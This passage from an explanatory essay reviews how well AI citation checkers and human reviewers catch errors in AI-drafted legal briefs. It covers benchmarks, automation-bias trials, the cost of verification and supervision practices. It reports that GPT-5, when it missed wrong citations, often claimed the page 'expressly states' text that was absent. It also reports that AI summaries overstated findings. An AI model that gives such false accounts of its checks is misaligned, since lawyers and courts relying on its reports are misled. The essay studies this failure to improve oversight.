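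In one example, an opinion quoted a case for the principle that courts must read statements in context, but the page given to GPT-5 was about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and said the page contained a sentence about context, which it did not. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where GPT-5 missed a wrong page, it wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something absent from it. A lawyer who read that explanation instead of the page would not discover that the citation was wrong.

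Verma then told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic. With these instructions, GPT-5 caught 68.8% of the wrong pages in court opinions, up from 55.5%, but it also wrongly flagged 16.9% of the valid citations, up from 11.6%. The other models also flagged more of both the wrong and the valid citations.

### How well checkers catch overstatement

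None of these tests measures overstatement alone. The closest is the benchmark in *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026), which contains 3,396 short claims about recent decisions of New York's highest court. The claims are written like the notes that lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "holding that the evidence was admissible". For each claim, seven models received the full decision and classified the claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed.

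The models caught 93% to 100% of the false claims that changed a condition, for example from "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of". This is encouraging because dropping a condition is a common way to overstate a ruling.

Unlike a claim that removes a stated condition, many overstatements don't contradict the decision. For example, "Landlords are liable when they ignore a written complaint" goes further than a ruling about a landlord who ignored three complaints, but the court never said that one complaint was too few. This claim is closer to those in the benchmark that the decision did not address. Across the seven models, the checkers wrongly accepted 15.4% of such claims as supported, compared with 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted. Gemini 3 Flash, which also helped build the benchmark, accepted only 3.7% of the unaddressed claims, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted nearly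 half.

The 15.4% figure is only a rough guide to overstatement. The unaddressed claims contained invented details, arguments the court had not discussed and cases it had not cited, but no slightly exaggerated holdings. An exaggerated holding is closer to the actual decision, so a checker might well miss it more often.

Checkers also made mistakes by using information from outside the cited decision. Several models accepted a description of one appeal as being about "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", although the decision gave only the number of the statute. The models apparently supplied the rest from their training data. The description was correct, so the mistake was harmless. But a checker that does this might approve the sentence about landlords because another case supports it, even though the cited one does not.

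Using several models could help, because they often misjudge different claims. Only eight claims were misjudged by all seven models, although 290 were misjudged by at least three.

Teachers may learn more from the studies by Peters and Chin-Yee and by Belem and colleagues, in which AI summaries and paraphrases often overstated the scope or certainty of scientific findings. A teacher whose handout says that phones lower grades could give a model the handout and the study it cites, then ask whether the study showed a cause or a correlation and how many schools it covered. Kaliutau's results suggest that such specific questions work much better than asking whether the two texts mean the same thing.

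### What software can screen and what needs a reader

| Level of error | Best evidence from the tests | Sensible use of software |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated authority | GPT-5 found every planted case, but flagged a quarter of genuine cases missing from a free database | Screen everything, then confirm each flag in a full database |
| False quotation | GPT-5 found 95.2% of misquotes | Use an exact text search, then read around the quotation |
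| Misstated authority | GPT-5 found 83.2% of misrepresented holdings; Claude Code found 66.4% | Use a checker for a first pass, then read the decision |
| Overstated conclusion | Models caught at least 93% of changed conditions, but accepted 15.4% of unaddressed claims | Ask specific questions about scope and certainty, then read the decision |
| Misleading omission | None of the checker tests measured it | Search for later rulings, then read them |

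Software can now do most of the checking for invented cases and altered quotations. A text search without AI would have caught the planted misquotes, provided the full decision was available. It would not catch an accurate quotation that stops just before an important qualification, like the one about "forthwith" in *Precision Specialty Metals*.

Automatic citation checkers catch enough misstated holdings to be worth running, but a clean result is only weak evidence that a holding is stated correctly, and the checker's explanation may itself be false. It is still necessary to read any decision that matters to the argument.

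Omissions are the hardest errors to screen for because a checker that compares a sentence with its cited source tests only what the draft includes. Commercial research services list later decisions that cite a case, so a lawyer may find a ruling there that the draft left out, such as the later one in the landlord example. Liu and colleagues note that free databases such as CourtListener do not show whether a precedent is still good law.

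*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a broader test, which would check whether an authority supports a claim in the relevant jurisdiction and at the relevant date, and whether the answer left out other relevant authority. This is much closer to what a careful lawyer does, but the people who build the test would have to research the law on every question.

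Until such tests exist, a lawyer should open the cited decision whether or not the tool flags a problem. Someone who read only the passages GPT-5 flagged would have missed about one in six of the misrepresented holdings in the benchmark.

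## Whether people catch errors in AI drafts

A lawyer who opens the cited decision, or a teacher who rereads the essay, still has to notice when the draft claims more than its source does. That is harder after a computer has supplied an answer, because people tend to accept what a machine tells them, a tendency called automation bias. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues note in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) that this bias does the most damage when people accept a wrong answer on a task they would have done correctly alone.

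Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, breaks the risk of an AI tool into how often it fails, how serious the failures are and how likely someone is to catch them in time. Researchers have measured how often some legal products fail. Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, finds no comparable body of evidence on how serious the failures are or how likely people are to catch them, although the state's rules and guidelines treat careful human review as sufficient protection.

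### Law students working with AI

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), by Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, describes a trial in which law students completed six assignments a junior lawyer might get, such as analysing a complaint or drafting a persuasive letter. The researchers randomly assigned them to use Vincent AI (a legal tool that retrieves sources), OpenAI's o1-preview model or no AI. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports that the preprint covered 127 students. *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, by Clio, which now sells Vincent, gives 137 for the published version.

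Productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six assignments. The work was better in four of them, mostly because it was clearer, better organised and more professional. The evidence on accuracy was mixed. LawNext reports three hallucinations in the assignments completed with Vincent and 11 in those completed with o1-preview. The students had left these errors in their finished work. The totals exclude any errors the students caught, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

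Worledge and colleagues came closer to measuring one. In Los Angeles, court staff spend about four minutes on each debt collection file, checking over a dozen legal requirements before the collector can win by default. The researchers trained 66 law students to do this work and gave each 12 files, with up to ten minutes per file. One group worked without AI, while the other saw an AI recommendation on each requirement, with quotations linked to the original pages.

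The students with AI were correct about 5.3 percentage points more often than unaided students and worked about a quarter faster. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, but in a few cases they showed automation bias, accepting a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students had judged correctly. Overall, the AI's correct recommendations improved accuracy more than its mistakes reduced it.

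One requirement resembled checking a draft against its source, because students had to compare the sum requested with the sum in the original complaint. When the sums did not match, unaided students noticed in 11 of 18 reviews and assisted students in 17 of 18. Worledge and colleagues warn that this difference comes from only one or two cases. The students were also new to the task, and had a checklist and more time than court staff get. They had to decide whether a requirement was satisfied, which is usually a clearer question than whether a sentence overstates a ruling.

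AI may do more harm when a lawyer uses it to polish finished work. In a 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota, about 100 law students had 20 minutes to revise their own legal memos with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Weaker memos often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. All the students used AI to revise, so the trial could not compare the results with revision by hand. Some of the best memos would probably have scored lower the second time even without AI, because a very high first score is often partly luck. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about asking AI to improve a sound paragraph.

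### Doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a more direct test, a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

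Doctors who received recommendations with planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors whose recommendations contained no planted errors. The adjusted difference, averaged over all six cases, was 14 percentage points. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the difference on the altered ones was about 28 points.

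The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may exist because correct AI answers helped the comparison group, rather than because wrong ones misled the others. It also had no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the training helped. But it does show that doctors can still follow bad advice after 20 hours of training, which should worry a law firm that relies on a one-hour course.

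Reviewers catch more errors when they know the facts independently. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, researchers audited 50 AI drafts and found one that recorded a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked on the draft removed the false entry, and the least experienced doctor left it in. One error and six doctors are far too few to establish a reliable rate. *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes clinical notes, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

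A doctor who treated the patient can check the note against memory, but a lawyer who has never read the cited decision has nothing to compare the draft with, and a teacher who has marked 90 essays may not remember what a particular paragraph said. Omissions are hard even for doctors to catch because, according to the same review, the reader has to recognise what is missing.

### Obvious and subtle errors

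None of these experiments compared how often people caught obvious and subtle errors. Williams expects reviewers to spot a fabricated citation but struggle with a misinterpretation or an omission. This is a judgement rather than a measured result, though it is plausible and consistent with the court cases.

Researchers already have methods to test whether people catch errors in AI drafts. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a benchmark of scientific papers with planted errors graded as subtle, clear or blatant, though it tests AI reviewers, not people. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes planting errors in AI plans for writing tasks to test prompts that make people stop and think. An experimenter could give lawyers AI-drafted briefs with errors ranging from invented cases to overstated holdings and missing rulings. Half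 of the lawyers could see the cited decisions beforehand, and the experimenter could then count the errors each group caught.

There is even less evidence on teachers. In a pilot of AI marking software in schools around Puget Sound, in Washington State, teachers used the software for marking guides and feedback but did not treat its output as final. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) reports that they valued its written comments even when they doubted its scores. Teachers may therefore check a wrong score more carefully than a comment that wrongly calls a pupil's use of sources thorough. The teachers were volunteers, some did not complete the final survey, and the pilot did not measure how many errors they missed.

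### What checking costs

Checking an AI draft takes time, even for a reader who can find every error. In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Yuvaraj argues that the faster AI makes legal work, the more lawyers need to check its output by hand, so the net benefit is often negligible. Yuvaraj calls this claim a hypothesis in a shorter article, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

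Suppose an AI draft saves a lawyer two hours of writing on a brief with 20 citations. Spending six minutes checking each citation would use up all the time saved.

| Check | Time spent | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that each decision exists, at 1 minute each | 20 minutes | 100 minutes saved |
| Find the cited passage and compare it with the draft, at 5 minutes each | 100 minutes | 20 minutes saved |
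| Read each decision, at 15 minutes each | 300 minutes | 180 minutes lost |
| Read the five most important decisions and confirm that the other 15 exist | 90 minutes | 30 minutes saved |

The quickest check catches only fabricated authority, though it preserves most of the time the AI saved. Reading every decision is the best way to catch an overstated conclusion, but it takes more time than the AI saved.

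The table counts all this reading as time added by using AI, which is fair only if the lawyer would not have done it anyway. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on a Canadian legal website, makes this point, arguing that verification has always been part of the job. A careful lawyer who would have read all 20 decisions while drafting by hand spends those 300 minutes either way, and so still saves two hours by using AI. The reading is new work for a lawyer who used to copy citations from old briefs, but the duty to do it is much older than AI. Yuvaraj's argument is strongest when a lawyer already knows the relevant cases and the AI cites unfamiliar ones.

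Another objection in Slaw is that Yuvaraj has no measurements of how long lawyers take to check AI work. The critique has little more evidence for its own claim that editing is faster than writing, even with verification. A reader commented below the article that much of the burden is finding what the AI left out. An hour spent searching for omitted rulings would eliminate the saving in every row of the table except the first, though a careful lawyer drafting by hand would need to search too.

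Doctors may spend longer editing AI replies to patients than they would need to write their own, according to an analysis of 146,000 conversations reported in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). The student trials found clear time savings in legal work, but those figures include only the checking the students chose to do.

The usual answer to the cost argument is to concentrate checking where it matters most, as in the last row of the table and the sliding scale in Opinion 512. This is sensible, but it can miss errors. If the draft overstates one in ten of the 15 decisions that the lawyer never opens, the brief will contain one or two exaggerated holdings. The lawyer also has to guess correctly which citations matter, and in the Chicago Housing Authority case the lead lawyer dismissed an important one as "just an extra".

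Software can screen the remaining 15, and the 30 minutes saved would be enough to check several false alarms. However, the models Liu and colleagues tested did poorly on the subtler errors.

### What lawyers report about their own practice

Survey figures collected by Williams show that AI use is growing faster than supervision of it. The share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in 2025, and a later survey put organisation-wide use at roughly 40% in 2026. Nearly half of the law firm respondents had no AI policy, and most had received no training. In another survey, of 112 federal judges who responded, more than 60% said they used at least one AI tool, and 30% used AI for legal research.

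Lawyers differ in how much error they will tolerate. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a survey of 72 lawyers who use AI for legal work. Only 6% required perfect accuracy before using a tool, and 55% were comfortable with less than 90%. Accepting lower accuracy can be reasonable for a first draft if the lawyer corrects it. When asked what would make them use AI more, 35% put easier verification first and 21% chose better accuracy, which suggests that they see checking as a bigger obstacle than errors.

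None of these figures shows how often lawyers check AI drafts. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a survey of 380 Indian law students, those who had encountered fabricated citations reported checking more often. The researchers interpret this as a reaction to the experience, but students who check more will also find more fake cases, so the checking may have come first. Students who don't notice that a holding is overstated have no reason to become more careful because of it.

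People's reports of their checking may also differ from what they do. A lawyer who looks up 20 case names and one who reads 20 decisions can both truthfully answer "yes" to a survey question about whether they verify AI output. Busy people may misjudge their own work. In *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, many clinicians felt that AI drafts had lightened their workload, although measured time savings were inconsistent.

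A written policy doesn't prove that lawyers check AI output. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a law firm required independent verification of AI output and one of its lawyers filed hallucinations anyway. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-generated briefs because the penalties for not checking exceed the cost of checking. That may be true of many lawyers, but the growing number of court cases shows that others still don't check. Fear of sanctions also encourages lawyers to look for invented cases, because those are the errors most likely to be sanctioned.

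### What a reasonable supervisor can do

ABA Model Rule 5.1 requires law firm partners to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that the firm's lawyers follow professional conduct rules, and many schools' policies hold staff responsible for AI work. Telling reviewers to check everything carefully does little to prevent errors if they have little time and see the AI's version first. Supervisors can do more by having reviewers work out their own answer before they see the AI's.

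The most promising change is source-first drafting, in which the person reads the source before the AI describes it. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of AI help with legal complaints on 206 law students. According to Worledge and colleagues' account of the study, highlighting passages in the complaints, which directs students to the original words, cut the time they needed by 30% without a measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone, which make it easier to skip the original, improved neither speed nor quality.

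The software in the Los Angeles experiment works similarly. It extracts quotations from the court file, looks for each one in the original, and discards any it can't find before writing a recommendation. This makes false quotations unlikely, but the recommendation can still go beyond what the quotations support, and the software may have missed an important qualification.

A lawyer can apply the same idea without special software. In the landlord example, the lawyer would read the decision and write down that the landlord had ignored three complaints before asking an AI for a paragraph. If the AI's draft said "Landlords are liable when they ignore a written complaint", it would conflict with the lawyer's note. A teacher could read the essay, decide the mark and list the main points by paragraph before asking an AI to turn the list into comments. A comment that the essay ignores the opposing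 view would stand out if the list included "paragraph 4: opposing view".

A second reader helps if the two readers miss different errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, and people may miss the same errors more or less often than AI systems do. If two lawyers each caught 60% of overstatements independently, together they would catch 84%. But a second reader who knows that a colleague has approved the draft may read less carefully, so the supervisor should give the second reader the draft and the decisions without the first reader's notes.

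Finding no errors in a sample of AI summaries is evidence of their quality only if the person checking them would have noticed a bad one, a weakness of sampling that the contract example in Opinion 512 obscures. A supervisor can test this by planting known errors, including exaggerated holdings and missing rulings as well as fake cases, in practice drafts kept well away from real filings, and recording which ones staff catch. A single miss proves little. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) similarly explains that, in European law, proving psychological bias usually takes more than one decision. Results from several drafts would at least show whether staff are catching fake cases but missing the other kinds of error.

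Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* reports that the Minnesota researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when they are mentally tired or under artificially tight deadlines. Its author commented on a draft of the researchers' paper. A firm could also require lawyers to compare the text with its sources again after any AI rewrite, since a change of tone can alter a claim that someone has already checked.

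When checking everything would take too much time or money, Williams suggests that a lawyer can decline the task, do it without AI, or use AI only for the parts where the lawyer knows, and can check, how reliable it is. A solo practitioner, who has no second reader, could let the software organise the facts and tidy the prose but personally write every sentence that states what a court decided.
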